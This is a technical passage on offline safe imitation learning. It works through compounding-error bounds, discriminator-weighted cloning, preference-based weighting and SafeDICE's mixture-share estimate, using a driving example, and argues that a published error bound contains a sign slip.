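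Cutting the trajectories into shorter pieces does not solve this. Burnwal and colleagues train *SafeMIL* on pieces of 5 or 10 steps, and acknowledge that a piece of a non-preferred trajectory can show preferred behaviour and so get the wrong label. About 90 per cent of the 5-step pieces contain none of the 20 unsafe steps if those steps are scattered at random, and about 98 per cent contain none if the steps form a single run. *SafeMIL* relies on averaging over many pieces to recover the signal.

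With few labels, the learner can also mistake a coincidence for what makes behaviour unsafe. If all ten labelled trajectories happen to come from rainy days, rain could separate them from the archive better than red-light crossings do, because the archive contains many such crossings too. The learner might then avoid wet roads. Timing is another problem because unsafe steps can come after the decision that caused them. For example, a driver who enters a bend too fast may leave the road a few seconds later.

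In the *OSIL* experiments, Burnwal and colleagues compared the total cost that their model predicted for each unlabelled trajectory with the true total. The model recovered the true totals on three of six tasks and partially recovered them on the other three. This is encouraging, but a correct total doesn't prove that the model assigns cost to the right steps. For example, if every unsafe trajectory is also fast, a model that assigns cost to speed could get the totals right.

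### Nothing corrects a mistake

Even a learner told exactly which demonstrations to copy could break the cost limit. Supervised learning usually assumes that training and test cases come from the same distribution. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) points out that this assumption fails for imitation, because a policy's actions influence which states it meets next. This causes the compounding errors described earlier. During offline training, the learner gets no data on the results of its own mistakes, and no expert shows it how to recover.

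*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose the policy makes an error with probability ε at each step and never recovers from the first one. The first error happens at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and it ruins the remaining H − t + 1 steps, where H is the length of the episode. When errors are rare, the expected number of ruined steps is about εH²/2, which grows with the square of the episode's length. If ε is 1 in 10,000, an average of 48 steps are ruined in an episode of 1,000 steps, and 187 in an episode of 2,000.

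Now suppose that every ruined step has a cost of 1. The demonstrations had a cost of zero, but the policy's average cost over 1,000 steps is 48, nearly twice a limit of 25. The error rate would have to fall to about one in 20,000 to meet the limit. The cost is also spread unevenly across episodes. About nine in ten have no error, and the rest have an average cost of roughly 500.

This is a worst case, and later work found that it is not inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, look at the probability that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in an episode, where earlier analyses had counted errors step by step. Until they first disagree, both are in the same states. The probability is therefore the same whether the expert or the learner is driving, and recordings of the expert are enough to estimate it. They show that behaviour cloning with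 the logarithmic loss from the first section keeps it small. With probability at least 1 − δ,

return(expert) − return(learner) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible return, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the episode does not appear. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = H, and the loss grows in proportion to the length instead of its square. Foster and colleagues also trained policies for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the gap to the expert did not widen as episodes got longer. The result requires a deterministic expert who is among the candidate policies, and the learner must use the same policy at every step, or at least share its parameters between steps.

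The bound also applies to cost if we let the reward at each step be 1 minus the cost. Suppose the demonstrators follow the careful policy Y from the previous section, with a cost of 20 per episode and a limit of 25. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and no step has a cost above 1. To stay within the limit, the learner can add at most 5 to the demonstrators' cost. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees this only with about 28,000 demonstrations. The archives in Jang and colleagues' experiments have 2,000 to 5,000, and a neural network can represent far more than a million policies. A real policy may need much less data than the bound suggests, but the bound doesn't guarantee that it will stay within the limit.

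The disagreement probability is more useful for bounding the violation ratio. If the learner departs from the demonstrators in 2 per cent of episodes, its violation ratio can be at most 2 percentage points higher than theirs, however high the cost of those episodes.

A mixed archive weakens these guarantees. An archive with many drivers looks random to the learner even if each driver is consistent, because some stop at a junction where others drive on. When the expert acts at random, Foster and colleagues' general bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as much data.

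Continuous actions, which all the robots in this field have, are a further problem. A learned steering angle will almost never match the expert's exactly, so the learner deviates, if only slightly, from the first step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the episode. This can happen even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that small disturbances die out on their own. The result covers any algorithm, including offline reinforcement learning, that learns only from expert data and produces a smooth, deterministic policy. In a simulation of a deliberately difficult system, taking no action led to smaller long-run errors than any of the learned policies.

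These are constructed worst cases, and Foster and colleagues' walking robot, which also has continuous actions, showed no such growth. Simchowitz and colleagues also find ways around the problem, such as policies that commit to several actions at a time ("action chunking") and demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. An offline learner can use action chunking, but it can't collect more varied data.

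Purely safe demonstrations may especially lack variety. Careful drivers rarely drift onto the verge, so their recordings contain few examples of getting back onto the road. Reckless drivers may have recorded some good recoveries, but these are in trajectories the learner is supposed to avoid.

Safe demonstrations still help a lot. Liu and colleagues report that cloning only the safe trajectories in their benchmark kept the average cost below the limit on all 38 tasks, while cloning all the trajectories often pushed it above the limit. This suggests that, at least in these simulations, choosing what to copy matters more than compounding error. But they needed the recorded costs to identify the safe trajectories, and the limit applied only to the average cost.

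### When avoidance is the easier task

Avoiding unsafe behaviour can be easier than copying good behaviour when there is a short list of forbidden actions. Engineers would need no labelled demonstrations to add a rule that stops a car from entering a junction on red, but they would still need many recordings to teach it to drive well.

For this to work, the list must be complete, the car must recognise when a rule applies, and it must always have a permitted action left. A car that approaches a red light at 100 km/h may not be able to stop in time, so the rule must also limit its speed before the junction.

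Bad examples are also enough when there are few alternatives or when most actions are harmless. If a road has two lanes and one is closed, ruling out the closed lane leaves only the open one. A robot arm in an empty room with one fragile vase can do almost anything as long as it stays away from the vase. Driving in traffic is harder because only a narrow range of behaviour is both safe and useful. Chatbots are harder too, because their designers can't list every toxic reply in advance.

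## How far do weighted copying and preference learning get?

Weighted behaviour cloning would solve the driving problem if somebody supplied the weights dP/dU. With a few labelled examples of good driving, a discriminator could estimate these weights directly. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset*, study that case and correct the loss as if the expert had recorded the whole archive. With labelled examples of bad driving, a discriminator can only estimate dN/dU. The mixture formula links the two ratios:

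dP/dU = (1 − α dN/dU) / (1 − α)

The unsafe share α is unknown, so the learner can't do the conversion. The baselines in most papers on offline safe imitation are different ways to learn without α.

Li and colleagues also work out which bad examples do harm. In the worst case, a policy cloned from a mixed archive stays worse than the expert no matter how much data is added, because other policies took wrong actions in states that the expert visits. If those policies never enter the expert's states, their recordings do little damage. The weights therefore matter most at places such as junctions, where good and bad drivers face the same situation and act differently.

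### Weighting by a plain discriminator

The simplest baseline takes the discriminator c from the first section and clones the archive with the weight 1 − c, minimising

−E over dU [ (1 − c(s, a)) log π(a | s) ]

An ideal discriminator gives these results on the driving example:

| Kind of step | Share of archive | Weight 1 − c* | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear lane | 46.0% | 0.82 | 63.7% |
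| B: shared road | 28.8% | 0.49 | 23.8% |
| C: red light crossed | 25.2% | 0.30 | 12.6% |

Weighting halves the red-light crossings but leaves six times as many as the preferred drivers make. It also cuts shared roads below the preferred drivers' 28 per cent, although driving on them is safe. (The percentages describe the weighted data. The clone's own driving can differ somewhat, since a new choice at one junction changes which roads the car reaches next.)

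More data would not remove the remaining crossings. The ideal weight is dU/(dU + dN), and the archive contains at least α dN of every kind of step, so the weight can't fall below α/(1 + α). With α = 0.4 that floor is 0.29, even for a step that no preferred driver takes. If 80 per cent of the archive were unsafe, the floor would rise to 0.44, so the method is weakest on the archives with the largest share of unsafe driving.

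A discriminator that fits its training data too well does even worse. *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) points out that this kind of training drives the discriminator's output towards 1 on every labelled step and towards 0 on every archive step. Every archive step then has a weight near 1, which amounts to plain cloning, with 25 per cent red-light crossings.

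### Subtracting the bad drivers

Xu and colleagues proposed discriminator-weighted behaviour cloning (DWBC) for this problem in ordinary imitation, where the labelled examples come from an expert and the archive contains more expert behaviour that isn't labelled. They used positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier when one dataset contains only positive examples and the other contains both positive and negative examples.

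Jang and colleagues turned the method round for non-preferred demonstrations, which makes it negative-unlabelled learning. Writing h(s, a) for the discriminator's output, training minimises

−η E over dN [ log h ] − E over dU [ log(1 − h) ] + η E over dN [ log(1 − h) ]

The first term raises h on the labelled unsafe steps, and the second lowers it on the whole archive, wrongly including the unsafe steps hidden there. The third term corrects this by modelling the hidden steps as η times the labelled distribution and subtracting their contribution.

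For a single state-action pair, the loss is

−η dN log h − (dU − η dN) log(1 − h)

Setting the slope to zero gives η dN/h = (dU − η dN)/(1 − h), which simplifies to

h* = η dN/dU

The policy then clones the archive with the weight 1 − h. Multiplying the archive's distribution by the ideal weight gives

dU × (1 − h*) = dU − η dN

So the method subtracts the bad drivers from the archive, and η decides how much of them to subtract. The right amount is η = α, which leaves (1 − α)dP. This table shows the driving example after rescaling each row to add up to 100 per cent:

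| η | A: clear lane | B: shared road | C: red light crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.0% | 28.7% | 21.3% |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 28.5% | 16.5% |
| 0.3 | 61.4% | 28.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.4 (the true unsafe share) | 70.0% | 28.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.42 | 72.1% | 27.9% | 0% |
| 0.6, if h stops at 1 | 78.7% | 21.3% | 0% |
| 0.8, if h stops at 1 | 88.8% | 11.2% | 0% |

At η = 0.4, the weighted archive matches the preferred drivers exactly, which the plain discriminator could not do. For η up to 0.42, no share is negative and the Bellman flow constraint is linear, so the result is also the stationary distribution of a real policy.

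When η exceeds 0.42, the loss has no minimum, so there is no best discriminator. At η = 0.5, for example, the factor dU − η dN for red-light crossings is 0.252 − 0.300 = −0.048. The loss on C is then −0.3 log h + 0.048 log(1 − h), which falls without limit as h approaches 1. Training can keep lowering the total loss by pushing h closer to 1 on red-light crossings. Because one network produces the outputs for all steps, this may distort its outputs on the others.

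### Why the choice of η matters so much

Jang and colleagues tried eight values of η on Walker, from 0.01 to 0.8. They found that performance depended heavily on the value, and that learning was unstable and sometimes degenerated. The calculation above suggests why. In the driving example, only one of their values, 0.4, works. The five smallest (0.01 to 0.2) leave at least 16 per cent red-light crossings, and the two largest (0.6 and 0.8) make the loss unbounded.

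Early increases in η also help less than later ones. Raising η from 0 to 0.1 lowers the rate of red-light crossings by about 4 percentage points, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the rate by 8. A designer who starts with a low η and sees little improvement could easily conclude that the method doesn't work.

For their main comparison, Jang and colleagues used the best-performing value of η. This favors the baseline, because finding that value requires running the policies, which the offline setting rules out. In the *SafeMIL* experiments, Burnwal and colleagues instead fixed η at 0.5 for every task, as Xu and colleagues had done in the original method. With this setting, DWBC's average cost was higher than plain cloning's on five of six tasks, though the difference was often smaller than the uncertainty in the results.

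A designer could estimate α by having people label a random sample of the archive. If 40 of 100 sampled trajectories are unsafe, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.5. Setting α to the lower end leaves 10 per cent red-light crossings, and setting it to the upper end makes the loss unbounded, so 100 labels are too few. The same labels would identify 60 safe trajectories, and copying those directly might be a better use of the effort.

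### Where the calculation is too tidy

The formula h* = η dN/dU is an idealised result. In practice, the discriminator takes three inputs: the state, the action and log π(a | s), the log-probability that the current policy gives to the action. Xu and colleagues added the third because states alone can mislead. If the labelled recordings show only the ends of journeys and the archive shows mostly the beginnings, a discriminator could separate the two sets by location and learn nothing about driving. A policy that has begun to learn gives expert actions a higher probability, which is a better clue than location.

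For a fixed policy, the state and action already determine log π(a | s), so a discriminator with unlimited capacity and data would reach η dN/dU with or without this extra input. In practice, the network is small, the data is limited and the policy keeps changing during training, so the output can differ from that value. Li and colleagues describe DWBC's weighting rule as biased or regularised, in contrast to their own.

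The version in the safety papers also differs from the original in using the simpler weight 1 − h. Xu and colleagues derived the original weight for archive steps, 1/(1 − h), by having the policy make the discriminator's task as hard as possible. In their setting, a high h marks expert behaviour. They kept h between 0.1 and 0.9 to avoid dividing by zero, so their weights range from 1.1 to 10. The original method had the highest score on 27 of 36 tasks with labelled expert data, but this is weak evidence about the adapted version, which uses different labels and weights.

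The same restriction would keep the adapted loss finite at any η. But it would also stop any weight from falling below 0.1, and at η = 0.4 the driving example would keep about 4 per cent red-light crossings instead of 2.

Small labelled sets also cause errors. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) warns that a severe imbalance between labelled and unlabelled data tends to bias the discriminator's decision boundary and makes the weights unreliable. *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) notes that discriminator-based methods overfit easily. A smooth discriminator, which gives similar outputs for similar steps, helps because it can't memorise individual recordings. Li and colleagues prove that, without a smooth discriminator, their weighted cloning is no better than cloning the labelled expert data alone.

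The calculation also assumes that the labelled bad drivers behave like the ones in the archive. If the archive's bad drivers crossed red lights in only 40 per cent of their steps, C would make up 17.2 per cent of the archive. The largest usable η would then be 0.172/0.60 = 0.29, although the true unsafe share is still 0.4. Jang and colleagues tested this kind of mismatch in a gridworld, where the labelled and hidden unsafe demonstrations mixed two bad routes in different proportions. The baselines, including DWBC, either followed unsafe routes or failed to recover the preferred one fully.

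Hoang and colleagues adapted DWBC again for datasets that include good examples as well as bad ones. Their version trains one discriminator for each kind of example and takes the difference between the two outputs, but the user still has to choose η.

### Learning from comparisons

Preference learning avoids estimating a share of the archive. It needs only judgements that one trajectory is better than another, and looks for a reward that explains them. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 for paired comparisons. If R(τ) is the total learned reward of trajectory τ, the model gives the probability that τ₁ is better than τ₂ as

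exp R(τ₁) / ( exp R(τ₁) + exp R(τ₂) )

Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts each step's reward to make the observed judgements as probable as possible.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX, the best-known method of this kind, in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. T-REX learns a reward by comparing short pieces of demonstrations that have been ranked from worst to best, then trains a policy on that reward by trial and error. The policy can therefore outperform the demonstrations, and it beat the best one on seven of eight Atari games.

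The offline safe imitation papers keep the reward model but have to drop the trial and error. They also have no ranking. Jang and colleagues and Burnwal and colleagues create one by assuming that every unlabelled trajectory is better than every non-preferred one. They then clone the archive with the learned reward as the weight, minimising

−E over dU [ R(s, a) log π(a | s) ]

Jang and colleagues call this baseline preference-based policy learning (PPL), and Burnwal and colleagues call it T-REX-WBC.

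### What the hidden unsafe trajectories do

The assumption behind the ranking is false whenever the archive contains unsafe behaviour. With 10 trajectories labelled unsafe and an archive of 2,000, 40 per cent of it unsafe, there are 20,000 pairs, of which 8,000 compare two unsafe trajectories. If the unsafe trajectories in the archive are on average as bad as the labelled ones, the ranking places the worse trajectory higher in about half of these 8,000 pairs, which is about 20 per cent of all pairs.

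On a simulated hopping robot, Brown and colleagues found that T-REX tolerated wrong judgements in up to about 15 per cent of pairs. When paid workers compared Atari recordings, between 12 and 37 per cent of their judgements were wrong, yet T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator on five of eight games. T-REX might therefore still work with an error rate of 20 per cent.

There is also a reason to expect the ranking to help on average. Suppose that every safe trajectory gets the reward G and every unsafe one gets the reward H. The average loss per pair is

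0.6 × log(1 + exp(H − G)) + 0.4 × log 2

The second term comes from the pairs in which both trajectories are unsafe. It doesn't depend on G or H, because the rewards of the two unsafe trajectories cancel. The first term falls as G rises above H. So the false pairs add noise, but the remaining 60 per cent still teach the learner to rank safe trajectories above unsafe ones.

This cancellation depends on treating all unsafe trajectories alike. A flexible reward model can also lower the loss on the false pairs by using a coincidental difference, such as rainy weather, between the 10 labelled trajectories and the 800 hidden ones. This is easier with few labels. That may be why Jang and colleagues found that PPL's results varied with the number of labels, and that it worked about as well as their own method on Walker when there were many labelled demonstrations.

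### From a learned reward to a policy

The driving example shows what the comparisons teach about single steps. Suppose that each comparison is between one step from the archive and one from the non-preferred set. Given two steps x and y, the odds that x is the one from the archive are dU(x)dN(y) to dU(y)dN(x). The Bradley–Terry model reproduces these odds when

R(x) = log( dU(x) / dN(x) ) + constant

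| Kind of step | R, archive with 40% unsafe | R, archive with none unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A: clear lane | 1.53 | 1.95 |
| B: shared road | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| C: red light crossed | −0.87 | −3.40 |

The values in the table are calculated with the constant set to zero. Hidden unsafe driving narrows the gap between A and C from 5.3 to 2.4 but leaves the order unchanged. The order would be the same for any unsafe share α below 1, because dU/dN equals α + (1 − α)dP/dN, which rises with dP/dN. Preference learning can therefore rank steps correctly without knowing α.

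Cloning needs more than a ranking, though, because the size of each weight matters. Comparisons only determine differences in reward, so adding the same constant to every step leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. This is harmless in T-REX when episodes have a fixed length, since every policy then gains the same bonus. In weighted cloning the constant determines how much unsafe behaviour remains:

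- If C has weight 0, the weighted data contains no red-light crossings, but shared roads fall from 28.8 to 17.8 per cent.
- If the constant is higher by 1, so that C has weight 1, red-light crossings make up 10.8 per cent.
- With a large constant all the weights are nearly equal, and the result approaches plain cloning.
- With the constant at zero, C has a negative weight, and the cloning loss falls without limit as the policy's probability of crossing approaches zero.

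One natural fix is to pass the reward through a sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1. With the constant at zero, the weight becomes dU/(dU + dN), the same as the plain discriminator's, so red-light crossings return to 12.6 per cent. On single steps, preference learning gets the same information from the data as the plain discriminator. It can do better with longer pieces, because it is much easier to tell which kind of driver produced a whole trajectory than a single step.

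The experimental results are mixed, as this analysis would suggest. In the gridworld from the previous section, Jang and colleagues found that PPL avoided the unsafe route completely, while DWBC came close to the preferred behaviour only at some values of η. On Cartpole, PPL had a lower return and a higher cost than plain cloning. In the *SafeMIL* experiments, T-REX-WBC had a lower average cost than plain cloning on five of six tasks. It improved safety most on a task in which a robot circles inside a boundary, but its return there was clearly lower.

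### What each method has to be told

| Method | What it needs besides the two datasets | Red-light crossings in the driving example | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | Nothing | 25.2% | Unsafe, with return intact |
| Plain discriminator | Nothing | 12.6% | Unsafe, with some loss of shared safe behaviour |
| DWBC, negative-unlabelled | η, ideally equal to the unsafe share | 2% at η = 0.4, 21.3% at η = 0.1 | Unsafe if η is too low, lost return or unstable training if too high |
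| Preference learning | A ranking, and a zero point for the reward | 0% to nearly 25.2%, depending on the zero point | Unsafe if the zero point leaves large weights on unsafe steps, lost return if it removes too much |

A designer who puts the cost limit before return should prefer an η that is too high to one that is too low. At η = 0.6, the car in the example would never cross a red light and would still spend a fifth of its steps on shared roads. But this assumes that h stops at 1, which the loss does not ensure. DWBC's training is therefore least reliable at the high values of η that a cautious designer would choose.

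## How does SafeDICE remove unsafe behaviour from mixed data?

SafeDICE makes the same subtraction as DWBC, but at a later stage. DWBC builds it into the discriminator's loss, which is why a high η makes training unstable. SafeDICE first trains an ordinary discriminator, whose loss doesn't involve the unsafe share, and then subtracts. It also adds a constraint that keeps the result within what a real policy could do, and a rule for choosing α without trial runs.

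### The target

The aim is to find the policy whose stationary distribution is closest to that of the preferred policy. The learner has no sample of dP, so Jang and colleagues rearrange the mixture formula and solve

minimise KL( dπ ‖ (dU − α dN) / (1 − α) )

With exact distributions and the true α, the second argument equals dP, so the best policy is the preferred one. Minimising the distance to a target also avoids the earlier problem, where maximising the distance from dN rewarded rare behaviour such as leaving the road.

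### Why subtraction needs a constraint

Written out, the Bellman flow constraint from the first section requires the time spent in each state to equal the starts and arrivals there:

Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ T(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)  for every state s

Here p₀(s) is the probability that an episode starts in s, and T(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in state s′.

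If dU and dN are exact and share the same starting conditions, their rescaled difference satisfies the constraint automatically, as in the DWBC calculation. A difference of estimates usually doesn't. Suppose that every episode starts at a bend. A car that enters slowly stays on the road until the episode ends, and a car that enters too fast spends the rest of the episode off the road. In the archive, 40 per cent of cars enter too fast. The discriminator recognises the steps off the road, and its weights cut them to a hundredth of their share, but it can't tell a fast entry from a slow one. With γ = 0.9, the shares are:

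| Kind of step | Archive | After reweighting | Closest valid distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering slowly | 6.0% | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| Entering too fast | 4.0% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| On the road afterwards | 54.0% | 83.9% | 89.1% |
| Off the road afterwards | 36.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

No policy can produce the reweighted column. The steps after the bend carry nine times the weight of the entry, so if fast entries make up 6.2 per cent, steps off the road would have to make up about 56 per cent. A policy cloned from that column would still enter the bend too fast in 40 per cent of episodes and leave the road each time. In the valid distribution closest to the column by KL divergence, about 1 per cent of episodes have a fast entry.

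The flow constraint therefore solves part of the credit assignment problem. The discriminator only has to detect the accident, and the constraint then lowers the weight of the decision that led to it.

### From a constrained problem to one minimisation

SafeDICE handles the constraint with Lagrange multipliers, like the λ that enforced the cost limit earlier. Each state has its own multiplier, ν(s), and the problem becomes

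max over d ≥ 0, min over ν:  −KL(d ‖ target) + Σ ν(s) [ starts and arrivals in s − time spent in s ]

This still involves averages over d, the distribution of a policy that nobody has run. Jang and colleagues follow DemoDICE, an earlier method for learning from good demonstrations, and rewrite everything relative to the archive. They define the weight w = d/dU and the quantity

r(s, a) = log( target / dU ) = log( (1 − α dN/dU) / (1 − α) )

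The discriminator gives the ratio dN/dU as c/(1 − c), so r can be computed without estimating densities. In the driving example with α = 0.4, r is 0.42 for a clear lane, −0.03 for a shared road and −2.53 for crossing a red light. It works like a reward, although the data contains no recorded rewards.

Collecting the terms for each state-action pair gives

A(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ν(s′)] − ν(s)

L(w, ν) = (1 − γ) E over p₀ [ ν(s) ] + E over dU [ w (A − log w) ]

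where s′ is the next state. The learner can estimate both averages from recordings: the first from starting states and the second from archive steps. The multiplier ν(s) acts as a measure of the prospects from state s. At the bend, the two entries have the same r, but the fast one leads to a state with a much lower ν, so its A is lower.

The next step swaps the order of the maximum and the minimum, which is valid if strong duality holds. Seo and colleagues state the condition for DexDICE, whose objective has the same form. For SafeDICE, the condition is that some policy visits exactly the state-action pairs where the target is positive. If the target is positive throughout the archive, the policy that generated the archive meets this condition.

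The inner maximum now has an exact solution. For a single pair, the slope of w(A − log w) is A − log w − 1, and setting it to zero gives

w* = exp(A − 1)

At this value A − log w* equals 1, so the whole expression w(A − log w) reduces to w*. What remains is one minimisation:

minimise over ν:  (1 − γ) E over p₀ [ ν(s) ] + E over dU [ exp(A(s, a) − 1) ]

A is linear in ν and the exponential is convex, so the problem is convex and every local minimum is a global one. This holds when ν is a table of values, but training can still get stuck in a local minimum when a neural network represents ν. When the target already satisfies the flow constraint, ν is the same in every state and the weights are target/dU. With α = 0.4, they are 1.52, 0.97 and 0.08, as before.

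The last step is behaviour cloning on the archive, weighted by w*. Seo and colleagues point out that in DexDICE, a Gaussian policy can't completely exclude an unsafe action at this step because it gives every action some probability.

### The algorithm

1. Train the discriminator c to tell the non-preferred set from the unlabelled set.
2. Set α to the smallest value of 1/c − 1 over the steps in the unlabelled set.
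3. Calculate r for each unlabelled step from c and α.
4. Update ν to lower the minimisation objective on a batch of recorded steps.
5. Update the policy by weighted cloning, with weights from the current ν.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5.

Jang and colleagues repeat the last two steps 1.2 million times on Walker, with batches of 512 steps. The exponential makes the objective numerically unstable, so their code minimises

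(1 − γ) E over p₀ [ ν(s) ] + log E over dU [ exp A(s, a) ]

which has the same minimum. Adding a constant to every ν leaves this version unchanged but multiplies all the weights exp A by a common factor. Only the relative weights matter, and the cloning loss divides by their sum.

The formula for A also needs the average of ν over possible next states, but the archive records only the one that occurred. *OSIL*, by Burnwal and colleagues, describes SafeDICE as using that single state in place of the average. This makes no difference if each action has only one possible outcome, but it favours gambles when outcomes are random. Suppose an action leads to a state with ν = 0 half the time and to one with ν = −5 otherwise. With γ close to 1, the exact calculation multiplies the action's weight by exp(−2.5) ≈ 0.08. Averaging over recorded outcomes instead gives a factor of (1 + 0.007)/2 ≈ 0.50,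 about six times as much. This could matter for driving, where a risky action usually goes well.

### Choosing α

The archive contains at least α dN of every kind of step, so α can't exceed dU/dN anywhere. SafeDICE uses the highest value that this allows:

α̂ = min dU(s, a) / dN(s, a)

In the driving example, the ratio is 4.6 for a clear lane, 0.96 for a shared road and 0.42 for crossing a red light, so α̂ = 0.42. The estimated preferred distribution is (0.721, 0.279, 0), compared with the true (0.70, 0.28, 0.02). Its error is 0.021 in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. The target for red-light crossings is zero, so its logarithm is undefined. Jang and colleagues therefore subtract 0.00001 from α̂ to keep the target positive, which the duality condition also requires.

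Substituting the mixture formula shows how far the rule overshoots:

α̂ = α + (1 − α) m,  where m = min dP(s, a) / dN(s, a)

Preferred drivers cross red lights one thirtieth as often as non-preferred drivers, so m is 0.033. The estimated unsafe share, α̂, is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.033 = 0.42, slightly above the true share of 0.4. The estimate equals the true share only if non-preferred drivers do something that preferred drivers never do.

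Statisticians call this problem mixture proportion estimation. The task is to estimate one component's share of a two-component mixture, given samples from the mixture and from that component. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) credits Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) with first treating the problem without assuming a particular form for the distributions. One of their results, which *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) restates, is that the component's largest possible share equals the smallest ratio of the mixture's density to the component's density. SafeDICE's rule applies this formula to state-action pairs.

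The largest possible unsafe share may not be the true one, because every smaller share also fits the data. The earlier table illustrated this with assumed unsafe shares, and *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) shows it in general. The usual remedy is to assume irreducibility, which means that the unknown component is not a mixture containing the known one. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) explains that this assumption is enough to identify the share.

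The preferred drivers narrowly fail it, because their distribution equals 3.3 per cent of the non-preferred distribution plus 96.7 per cent of (0.721, 0.279, 0). SafeDICE in effect assigns the preferred drivers' few red-light crossings to the non-preferred drivers and removes those crossings too.

Irreducibility can hold even when both groups do all the same things. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* gives the example of two bell curves with different means, where the known component's curve is at least as wide as the other. If preferred drivers average 50 km/h and non-preferred drivers 70, both with a standard deviation of 10, the ratio dP/dN is 0.14 at 70 km/h, 0.02 at 80 and 0.002 at 90. It keeps falling towards zero as speed increases, so the assumption holds, but the most informative steps are at speeds that few recordings contain.

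Jang and colleagues argue that m is probably tiny because the two policies behave differently. Their datasets allow a rough check, since m can't exceed the ratio of the two groups' expected costs. The average costs give ratios of 56.14/377.58 = 0.15 for Walker and 71.95/316.75 = 0.23 for Cartpole. The true m could be far smaller, but the costs alone can't confirm that.

### Correcting the error bound

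Jang and colleagues state that if m ≤ ε, the total variation distance between dP and the estimate is at most ε/(1 + ε). This bound is slightly too low. For example, if there are two kinds of step, with dN = (0, 1) and dP = (0.9, 0.1), and half the archive is unsafe, then dU = (0.45, 0.55), α̂ = 0.55 and the estimate is (1, 0). The error is 0.1, but the stated bound for ε = 0.1 is 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.091.

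The cause is a sign slip in the proof. The formula for α̂ gives

1 − α̂ = (1 − α)(1 − m)

but the proof has (1 − α)(1 + m). With the plus sign, the estimated shares in this example would add up to 0.82 instead of 1. The correct sign gives

estimate = (dP − m dN) / (1 − m)

dP − estimate = m (dN − dP) / (1 − m)

The error is therefore m/(1 − m) times the total variation distance between dP and dN. Since dP is at least m dN everywhere, the two distributions overlap by at least m, and their distance is at most 1 − m. The factors of 1 − m cancel, so the error is at most m, and therefore at most ε. The error in the example equals this bound. The main conclusion still holds because the error goes to zero as ε does.

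Under the corrected formula, the expected cost of the estimate is the preferred policy's cost minus m/(1 − m) times the amount by which the non-preferred cost exceeds the preferred cost. So if non-preferred behaviour has a higher cost, the ideal rule always errs towards lower cost. It may lose return when unsafe behaviour has a higher return, but this is the right trade-off for a designer who puts the cost limit first.

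All of this assumes exact densities. The bound doesn't cover errors in the discriminator, in ν or in the cloned policy.

### One score can decide α

A trained discriminator only approximates dU/dN, and SafeDICE takes the minimum of its estimates. An archive of 2,000 episodes with 1,000 steps each has two million scores, and the highest one sets α. In the driving example the highest score should be 0.70. If a single step gets a higher score and the discriminator is otherwise accurate, the target changes as follows:

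| Highest score in the archive | α̂ | Red-light crossings left in the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (correct) | 0.42 | 0% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 7.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 13.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 20.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 24.8% |

A single score of 0.9 undoes most of the subtraction, since plain cloning gives 25.2 per cent. Taking a minimum also doesn't average out errors. Even if the discriminator is right on average, the most extreme of two million estimates will probably be too extreme, which makes α̂ too low. This error is in the unsafe direction, whereas the ideal rule errs on the safe side.

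The opposite failure can occur if the discriminator memorises its training data and gives every archive step a low score. If the highest score is 0.4, for example, α̂ is 1.5, which is impossible because a share cannot exceed 1.

Jang and colleagues reduce such errors with a gradient penalty, which discourages the discriminator from changing its output sharply between similar steps. The strength of this penalty (0.1 in their experiments) affects the highest score and therefore α̂. SafeDICE thus has a hyperparameter, although they describe it as having none and α itself needs no tuning.

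A designer could ignore a few stray scores by replacing the minimum with a low percentile, and could treat any negative shares as zero, but would have to choose the percentile. Seo and colleagues call the mixing share "notoriously hard to identify" and avoid estimating it in DexDICE.

### Removing parts of the method

In an ablation on Walker, Jang and colleagues replaced SafeDICE's rule for α with fixed values from 0 to 0.8, clipping the expression inside the logarithm whenever it would have been negative. Performance varied with α, and the value set by the rule did best. This suggests that the discriminator's extreme scores were usable on that task, at least with the settings they used.

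Removing either the flow constraint or the labelled demonstrations made the results worse. The flow constraint result supports the argument from the bend example that reweighting single steps is not enough.

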